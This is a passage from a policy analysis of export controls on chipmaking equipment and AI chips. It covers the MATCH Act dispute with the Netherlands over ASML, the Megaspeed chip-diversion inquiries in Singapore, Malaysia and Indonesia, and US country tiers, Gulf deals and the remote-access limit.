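Export licensing does not affect machines that have already left the exporting country, including those that Chinese companies bought in the summer of 2023. But lithography machines need spare parts, repairs and adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers, so limits on servicing can reduce the value of machines that Chinese factories already own.

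Since October 2022 an American engineer has needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even when the equipment is entirely foreign. A Dutch engineer faces no equivalent rule, which is an important gap in the Dutch controls. The Dutch government can, however, require licences to export controlled parts and software, and in 2024 it reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its systems in China. Servicing was still in dispute in 2026, which suggests that ASML continued to do at least some of it.

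### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology. The advocacy group FDD Action, in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), supported this as a way to close the "allied gap".

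The Dutch government objected to a US bill to curb ASML's sales. A ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Sjoerdsma said the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China. According to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, the government would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passed and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

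Estimates of the damage to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimated that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). If China still accounted for a fifth of revenue in 2028, a 10 percent cut would equal about half of ASML's sales there, whereas Sjoerdsma feared that ASML would lose all of them.

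The 150-day deadline is shorter than the six months the Dutch took to bring their first controls into force, but far longer than they needed in 2024. A willing government could probably meet it for controls on a list of machines. Matching the American limits on servicing would take longer if it required new legislation.

The United States has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts. But American officials cannot search a Dutch warehouse or bring a case in a Dutch court without Dutch help. Forcing a capable ally to adopt a rule it rejects could therefore bring its written rules into line with American ones while making its officials less eager to share information or investigate violations. Threatening to use the leverage may still work, as the threat of sanctions probably did with Japan in 1987, particularly if Washington leaves room to negotiate.

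Faisal reports that lawmakers have already softened the servicing provision, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a ban. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. But Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to travel to Washington that week to argue against it.

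## Malaysia, Singapore and the diversion of AI chips

Malaysia and Singapore cannot stop AI chips at the factory, as the Dutch government can with lithography machines, because companies elsewhere design, make and sell them. Officials in the two countries mostly encounter the chips in shipments, on invoices or in data centres. US officials suspect that smugglers have been sending Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia. Four governments have looked into one Singapore company, Megaspeed, and their accounts of who asked whom for help do not fully match.

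### A permit to leave, but none to enter

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin. Malaysia adopted the rule under American pressure, and it also covers transit and transshipment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs officers can therefore seize a server that is only being transferred between planes. The permits come under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so the government already had the legal authority it needed.

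Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, as Teoh (2026) points out in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, so officials have no starting figure for how many have entered the country. Suppose companies bring 10,000 AI servers into a country in a year and permits show 500 leaving. Officials should then be able to find 9,500. If they find only 9,100, they know that 400 are missing, even if they have never caught a smuggler. IAEA inspectors do the same calculation with plutonium. Malaysia's permits provide the number of lawful departures, but customs declarations record imports only by tariff code and whatever description the importer gives.

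Requiring a full import licence would slow down every legitimate data centre, and Malaysia wants more of them. Under a notification requirement, importers would file the servers' serial numbers and address but would not have to wait for approval. Officials could then check this list when asked where a server had gone.

Malaysia also does not require data centres to disclose their end users. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. The new American rule on remote access begins to apply at 760 chips, which need roughly one megawatt, since an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. Much of the 700 megawatts may run ordinary servers or older chips, but it is so far above one megawatt that rented compute could easily matter more than smuggled chips.

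Nvidia fills part of this gap. It requires its cloud partners to share some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. But Nvidia profits when its partners buy more chips, and Malaysian officials have no part in setting or checking the limit.

American rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Since October 2023 a company with headquarters in China has needed a US licence for advanced chips even when it buys them through a subsidiary in a third country, and on 31 May 2026 the US government issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Malaysia's permit rule does not depend on ownership. A Chinese-owned firm could bring a server into Malaysia and run it there for years without a permit, because the server never leaves. In 2025 Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company in the country was developing AI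 on servers with Nvidia chips, and it found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That finding could be correct under Malaysian law even if someone had broken an American rule.

### Two seizures at the airport

Customs officers announced two seizures of AI servers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026, both in its free trade zone.

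| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June | 15 October |
| Servers seized | 72 | 30 |
| Value | 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) | About 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million) |
| Value per server | 0.73 million ringgit | 1.67 million ringgit |
| False description | "Computer components" | Electric components |
| Charges mentioned | None | None |

Each time, the shipper named Malaysia as a transit destination, which drew less attention than the real one. The servers then landed in the free trade zone under a false description, and somebody planned to fly them on to another Asian country without a permit. Officials have not named the country the servers came from or the one they were going to. The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, so they may have been newer models, or customs may have valued them differently.

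These seizures are better evidence about Malaysia than its permit rule alone, because officers opened the boxes and recognised what was inside. Neither announcement explained what prompted the inspections. The seizures show at least that Malaysia was willing to act, and they also show some skill if officers picked the crates out of ordinary traffic rather than following a foreign agency's tip. The number of seizures is little guide to the share of smuggled shipments that customs intercepts, but the airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, offered one clue by saying that the October shipment was probably linked to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the June shipment.

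Customs called in a Malaysian company each time to assist the investigation. A prosecution would deter others more than a seizure does, because a company that only files paperwork for a fee doesn't own the servers and loses nothing when officers seize them. At about 10 kilowatts each, the 102 seized servers would draw about one megawatt.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, nine times the number in Malaysia's two seizures. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

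### The suspicion against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud computing company with affiliates in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. US authorities are investigating whether it helped Chinese customers obtain Nvidia chips that US rules bar them from getting. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

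Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. It said in a December 2025 statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed it over six months and had found "no evidence" of illicit transfers (quoted in China Money Network, 2026, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*). Nvidia has also said that it investigated and debunked the claims of diversion in 2025. Megaspeed repeated its denial in November 2026 and said that Huang had held no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

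The inspections support the company less than its statement suggests, because a visit can't account for servers that nobody asked to see. How much an inspection proves depends on who chooses the sample. If one in ten of a company's servers is missing and inspectors pick 20 at random from a full list of purchases, they have an 88 percent chance of finding that at least one is gone. If the company chooses which 20 to show them, the chance may be close to zero. None of the three reviewers has published its method.

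Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to review its export control compliance and make a full inventory of its graphics processors (Cheong, 2026). An audit that a suspect pays for invites doubt, but BIS could easily check this one by matching the inventory against serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, then inspecting a random selection of the processors in person.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The licence requirement covers every item under US jurisdiction, though *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring the company from US-made semiconductors. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion,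 and does not state that any diversion has occurred.

### Singapore's own inquiry

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. No foreign government had asked them to, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' 12 November statement, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without the goods entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

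Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the police looked for offences under its own law. Lying to a supplier to buy goods can be fraud there, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. An example would be telling an American server maker that the machines will stay in Malaysia while planning to send them to China. To prove it, prosecutors need evidence of what the buyer told the supplier, which the supplier holds, and of where the servers ended up, most of which foreign governments hold.

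Singapore's investigators got neither in full. They interviewed Huang on 24 June 2025, the day of the American visit, and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed any offence over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, barred her from returning and gave back her passport, and she left the same day. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

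Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud over the purchase of servers. The ministry does not name the defendants, and it describes the Megaspeed inquiry as still open. The prosecutions suggest that Singapore is willing to enforce, since it brought the first charges months before it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed. They also show the limits of relying on fraud law. If a supplier never asks where its servers are going, the buyer has no need to lie, and the police may have no offence to investigate.

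### Malaysia's changing account

Malaysia's ministers gave several accounts of the case within a few days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". On 13 November the trade ministry denied that it had cleared either company. It said that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were regular monitoring, and that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia chips out through Malaysia.

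The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then disclosed that the police had been investigating since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that they were responding to American allegations and examining whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub or working through local proxy companies. Saifuddin would not tell reporters whether the police had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

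These statements could all be literally true. The police may have been studying the trade as a whole while nobody was investigating Speedmatrix in particular. But the trade minister was still waiting for credible evidence or a formal request 19 months into a police inquiry on the same subject, so he either knew little about that inquiry or chose his words narrowly. Outsiders cannot tell which. The ministry's statement of 13 November is more revealing because it shows that, 16 months after the permit rule began, officials still had to find out whether chips had left the country. A register of imports would have given them somewhere to start.

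On 19 November a deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, promised parliament a review of whether chips had left Malaysia and whether the shipments had complied with local laws, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). The review could find a shipment lawful even if the servers went straight to China, because servers that left before July 2025 did not need Malaysia's new permit. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month before the permit rule started.

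Malaysia has a good deal to lose from investigating chip diversion closely. Data centres made up 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9 percent, of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4 percent in 2021. But the Megaspeed scandal has already cost the country money. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing for planned data centres had stalled until Washington's intentions became clear, and YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value within days. One banker said that no lender will lend to a company once the United States starts investigating it. As with the FATF grey list, private lenders reacted before any government had imposed a penalty, and this may give Malaysia a stronger reason to tighten its rules than a diplomatic complaint would.

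### Empty racks in Indonesia

According to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026), Indonesian police searched the premises of PT Megaspeed International Indonesia earlier in 2026 after the FBI asked for help tracing chips. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no graphics processors. The source, a senior Indonesian official who spoke anonymously, alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed's companies had bought probably went to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it then went on to China, possibly by private jet. One police general declined to comment and another did not reply.

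*Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026), an Indonesian newspaper report from the following day, described a joint search by the national police and the FBI. It said that the coordinating minister for political and security affairs, Dudung Abdurachman, had spoken about the case, which makes the search itself hard to doubt.

Unused racks are evidence that nobody installed the chips in them, but they don't show where the chips are now. Megaspeed used another company's office in Jakarta and rented space on an industrial estate 45 kilometres to the east, and it is unclear from the anonymous account which of the two held the racks. The search took place at least six months after BIS interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in Singapore, which was plenty of time to move hardware.

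Each of the four governments held part of the evidence:

| Government | What it could see | What it did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sales records of American suppliers | Checked one site, opened a criminal inquiry, later listed seven companies | Power to search in Asia without local help |
| Singapore | Company officers and customs declarations | Interviewed the chief executive, held her passport, prosecuted other firms | Supplier records and proof of where the servers went |
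| Malaysia | Cargo at the airport and servers in data centres | Seized two shipments, visited data centres | Records of imports and names of end users |
| Indonesia | The local subsidiary's premises | Searched them for the FBI | Chips to find, by the time police arrived |

### Who asked whom

Singapore has made the most detailed complaint. Its police needed information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and said the company gave limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025 police and prosecutors asked US authorities to help secure that cooperation. Since September 2025 they have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Sixteen months after the first request, the ministry said it had received limited help. It did not accuse Supermicro of any offence.

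The two US departments published their joint statement four days later, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in public reporting. It covers the June 2025 visit and the criminal inquiry, but not Supermicro or Singapore's requests. American officials may have had good reasons to hold back, since investigators often withhold information to protect an ongoing case, and US law restricts sharing evidence from grand juries, the panels that decide on federal criminal charges. The ministry also doesn't make clear whether it formally requested legal assistance or only raised the matter in meetings.

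Even so, Singapore's request tested US willingness to help in nearly the way a specific tip tests a partner state's. Singapore named Supermicro, a company under US jurisdiction, and explained what it needed. An American official who wanted to help could have asked the company for the records, as the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia.

The two governments also give different accounts of the June 2025 visit. In the American account, BIS agents worked with Singaporean law enforcement. In the Singaporean account, the visit was a voluntary check, and Singapore first learned then of the American interest in Megaspeed. Both can be right if BIS told Singapore of that interest shortly beforehand. In that case the two countries had been investigating the same company separately for about four months. Singapore had already charged three men in February 2025 with lying about servers, so Washington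 had a public sign that Singaporean police were interested in the same trade.

Malaysia's position is harder to assess. Anwar said that it had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore said it had sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", and the servers went to Malaysia. Formal requests normally pass between justice ministries or attorneys general, but police forces can ask one another informally by telephone or at a meeting. Both governments' statements could therefore be true if Singapore asked Malaysia only informally.

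A shared log would settle such disputes. Each entry would need little more than the goods concerned and the dates of the request and the reply. FATF already collects something similar for its evaluations. A log for chips would record American replies as well as Asian ones. Singapore and the United States discussed the Megaspeed case in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026).

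### "We do not enforce America's export controls"

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that "We do not enforce America's export controls," but that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. The newspaper report *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) also quotes him on American help with the inquiry: "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

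His position has a respectable legal basis. No state has to apply another state's laws, and Japan declined on similar grounds to control re-exports in the 1980s. But Singapore could choose to act. It joined the export bans on Russia, which the UN had not ordered, by adopting its own restrictions. It could do the same for AI chips, as Malaysia did when it turned an American concern into a Malaysian permit rule. Singapore has good reason to avoid this, because a ban that everyone would understand as aimed at China would hurt it much more than one aimed at Russia.

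Malaysia has the law that American officials wanted but has announced no prosecutions under it for AI chips. Singapore has no such law but has charged eight people and companies. An index that gives points for statutes would favour Malaysia here, even though Singapore may well deter smugglers more.

Singapore's geography also limits what it could enforce. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there. Customers order through Singapore companies and have the goods sent elsewhere. Even if the 1 percent refers to all of Nvidia's chips, about 95 percent of those billed to Singapore went to other countries. Most of them never crossed its border, so its customs officers could not inspect them. Singapore does have paperwork, such as invoices, bank payments and company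 registrations, that can show who was really buying.

### A mechanism for American checks

Wong's alternative is "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Singapore would share information and help US officials carry out checks on its territory, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. In return, it wants companies that use chips in Singapore to keep what its officials call trusted access to American technology. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, discussed practical arrangements on 17 November with Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS. The day before, Washington had announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries would need a licence. Wong said that Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment and was more concerned about chips for local users.

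This arrangement is easier for Singapore than imposing its own ban, because American inspectors would make the accusations and American officials would impose the penalties. One advantage for Washington is that BIS would not have to rely on a partner's judgment of who had broken American rules.

The arrangement's value depends on two details that neither government has published: whether companies must accept inspections, and whether American investigators would get business records as well as site visits. The June 2025 check was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could presumably have refused. BIS can respond to a refusal by blocking sales, but a smuggler who already has the chips may not care. A stronger arrangement would make consent to inspection a condition of buying the chips, backed by a Singapore law. Investigators would also need business records, because visits to data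 centres in Singapore would cover only the 1 percent of Nvidia's sales delivered there.

Malaysia may need the opposite arrangement. Many of the servers are there, so inspectors could learn a great deal from visits, but the contracts that show who bought or rented the servers may be in Singapore or China. An agreement with only one of these countries would give investigators only part of the evidence they need.

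### How well Washington did its own part

The American departments point to their prosecutions. Seventeen defendants in six investigations face charges over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, and total penalties in export control cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. The joint statement doesn't give the number of BIS officers or end-use checks in Southeast Asia, which would be better evidence of whether Washington can follow up on what it asks of its partners. If one officer had 500 data centres and resellers to cover and completed two visits a week, or about 100 a year, each site would be checked once every five years, while the owner of a server can move it in an afternoon.

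The timing of the Entity List decision is harder to defend. BIS interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025 but did not list the company until 17 months later, in November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal. Listing requires only a significant risk of diversion, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction. Prosecutors may still have wanted to keep their evidence secret, but secrecy can't fully explain the delay because Megaspeed had known of the American interest since the interview.

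Megaspeed apparently kept importing during those months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports a Bloomberg finding that it brought in $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off. The imports may have been lawful, because Nvidia's "no sell" list was a private company's decision, and server makers and resellers could hold stock that Nvidia had already sold. An Entity List entry, however, puts a legal duty on every seller of items under US jurisdiction. Malaysia's two seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million together, or 3 percent of the value of those imports. If even a tenth of the imported chips went on to China, an earlier listing might have stopped more chips than the seizures did.

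The listing may also be easy to avoid. It names three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. One of the Malaysian entries is PT Megaspeed International, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and the Jakarta subsidiary has almost the same name. A buyer can register a new company within days, and a supplier who checks only for listed names would not recognise it. Singapore and Malaysia would have to notice that the new company had the same directors, address or bank account as a listed one, and tell BIS in time for it to act.

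## How the United States decides which countries may receive AI chips

The Entity List restricts exports to individual companies. A licence requirement for a whole country is harder to evade because every buyer there needs permission, but it also burdens honest buyers, so the choice of countries matters a lot. Since January 2025 Washington has sorted the world's countries into tiers, made separate deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and drawn up a short list of places it considers risky.

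### Three tiers and a cap

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised the agency's chip controls, added a control on model weights that the government later dropped, and created new licence exceptions. The rule required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that differed by country.

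The top tier included the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, whose companies could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. More than 100 countries were in between, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the UAE.

Each middle-tier country had a cap for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 units, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 of the newer B200s. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

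Large cloud companies could avoid the caps by becoming approved users, which required them to meet American standards for physical and computer security and to report regularly. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Such a company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia without using any of Malaysia's cap.

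BIS gave two broad grounds for placing countries in the top tier. Their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion, and their technology industries were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The first ground is about enforcement, but the second favours rich allies with large technology companies. The tiers evidently did not follow a ranking of export controls, since Singapore and Latvia were in the middle tier despite ranking fifth and sixth in the world on the Peddling Peril Index. That index is a weak guide to policing, however, as its treatment of Latvia shows. The tiers did not simply follow alliances either, since Poland and Portugal belong to NATO and still had caps.

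The European Union complained at once. Only ten of its 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely among all of them. Two European commissioners said publicly that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. In May 2025, the week companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement came amid protests from both industry and allies.

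Nobody enforced the caps, so there is no evidence on whether they would have reduced smuggling. They might have made large hubs less attractive, but a smuggler needs a few hundred chips at a time, far fewer than a cap of 50,000.

### The Gulf bargains

Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed American licences for chips before the Diffusion Rule existed, because BIS extended its chip controls to several groups of countries in October 2023. One of those groups covers missile technology risks and includes both Gulf states. Washington could therefore offer licences in exchange for concessions.

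During President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. G42 alone could have received up to 100,000 chips a year, twice as many as the Diffusion Rule's cap allowed the whole country over three years, though G42 could also have applied for approved-user status.

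In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diversion. It also promised to help pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. Better protections might keep chips from reaching China, but the investment would not affect that.

Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with Washington in November 2025. The Commerce Department then authorised the Emirati company G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for checking that companies meet the conditions of their export licences. The announcements included no role for an independent inspector, so BIS depends heavily on what the companies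 report and on the access that the Gulf governments allow.

The approvals show what the companies may buy, not what they have received. Figures for chips received are rarer, but Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 older A100 chips in the UAE. New licences let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Converted by TPP, the total is about 26,000 H100s, or half of the old national cap. In late 2026, a count of chips installed in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would be better evidence about the bargains than another round of approvals.

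The UAE's ports made it an odd choice for generous treatment. Its share of Russia's imports of listed goods rose sharply after 2021, and the Khan nuclear smuggling network had worked from Dubai. The best defence of the bargain is that it doesn't rely much on the ports, because tens of thousands of chips in one campus with a known owner are much easier to count than the same number spread among resellers. Its weakness is the penalty, because a government that has accepted billions of dollars of investment will find it awkward to cut off the investor over a few missing servers.

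### Five countries on a list

The Trump administration took a third approach in the rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives one reason for all five, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored the older licence requirements that cover the Gulf.

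The Megaspeed case probably explains why the four Asian countries are on the list. They are exactly the countries where the company operates, with its headquarters in Singapore and affiliates in the other three. BIS has not given that as the reason, and Malaysia's airport seizures would be grounds for concern even without that case.

Brazil is harder to explain. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, reports that BIS identified no Brazilian company and offered no specific evidence of diversion there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely explanation is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará. Souza's *Data center no Brasil*, an opinion column for the financial news site InfoMoney, points to a data centre in the same state for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

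These are inferences, and neither is an accusation that anyone smuggled chips. If they are right, the worry about Brazil is Chinese use of chips that stay in Brazil, which another part of the same rule already covers. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from that part, and much of TikTok's business is recommending videos. Brazil was on an earlier BIS list of transshipment points for Russia, but so were India and Turkey, which BIS left off the new list.

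The licence requirement does not apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter files reports. Queiroz describes these as monthly reports listing the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities and the recipients. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil without this licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply. Public buyers get no special treatment. Brazil's science ministry is planning a supercomputer that would cost about 1 billion reais and may need thousands of advanced chips.

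The exemption can be defended on enforcement grounds, because American prosecutors can reach a parent company in Seattle much more easily than a reseller in Jakarta, and the parent company has far more to lose. But the exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage, and governments on the list will reasonably wonder whether enforcement or that advantage was the main purpose.

Being on the list also disadvantages local chip designers. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that certain designs are controlled AI chips unless the designer can show otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries that face the licence requirement fewer ways to do so. A Singapore start-up that designs chips for cars could find it harder to get them made, even though it has no involvement in server smuggling.

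### Threats, and the missing exit

BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that "tolerate evasion," a threat aimed at governments that are unwilling to enforce the controls. But a willing government with only five overworked investigators might have the same trade figures, so BIS would have to determine whether a country is unwilling or unable to enforce the controls before choosing a penalty. BIS can also put individual companies on the Entity List.

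According to BIS's summary of the rule, the commerce secretary may add a country to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The summary does not explain how a country could leave the list. The rule is interim, so BIS could still add a procedure for this after reading the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS officers hold the licensing records and the results of end-use checks.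 They may well have given that evidence to the drafters, but the announcement does not show how much it influenced the choice of countries.

Singapore's government responded that it was "a trusted international business hub" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two of its ministries said they were studying the details. Most of the chips that Singapore's companies pay for go to other countries, and the new five-country requirement depends on where chips are delivered. If a Singapore company orders servers for delivery to the Philippines, the requirement does not apply unless the servers are later sent on to a listed country.

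### What 12 million units buys

The limit on rented computing power applies to data centres everywhere, so it doesn't depend on judging individual countries. It closes a gap that BIS had left open. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

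In Nvidia chips, the 12 million units of TPP that a data centre may provide to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries without a licence look like this:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the limit | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | About 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | About 36,000 | About 330 | 42 |

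A Chinese company could still train a useful model abroad while staying below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 757 H100s, just under the limit, the same run would take about five months. That is slow for a company racing its rivals, and the largest models of 2026 need far more computing.

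BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads. Otherwise, an operator could stay below the limit by dividing one large customer among, say, ten buildings. A customer might still be able to stay below it by renting from several unconnected operators. Splitting the work this way makes it difficult to train a single large model, but does not greatly hinder running a finished model for many users.

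Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. A partner government that let a data centre serve Chinese customers in 2025 can point out that BIS's own published opinions allowed it.

### Capacity, diversion or closeness

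Five countries that the Diffusion Rule treated alike now stand in quite different positions:

| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Middle tier, capped | No country-wide licence requirement |
| India | Middle tier, capped | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Singapore | Middle tier, capped | Licence required, except for American buyers |
| Brazil | Middle tier, capped | Licence required, except for American buyers |
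| UAE | Middle tier, capped | Licence required, with approvals under a negotiated deal |

Little of this can reflect changes in enforcement capacity, because customs services and courts don't change that much in 22 months. The tiers mixed enforcement capacity with political and economic closeness to the United States, and BIS published no scores, so countries couldn't see how they had done on either. The Gulf deals rested mainly on investment and diplomatic relations, with security conditions attached to particular companies. The November 2026 list comes closest to a judgment about diversion, at least in its stated reason.

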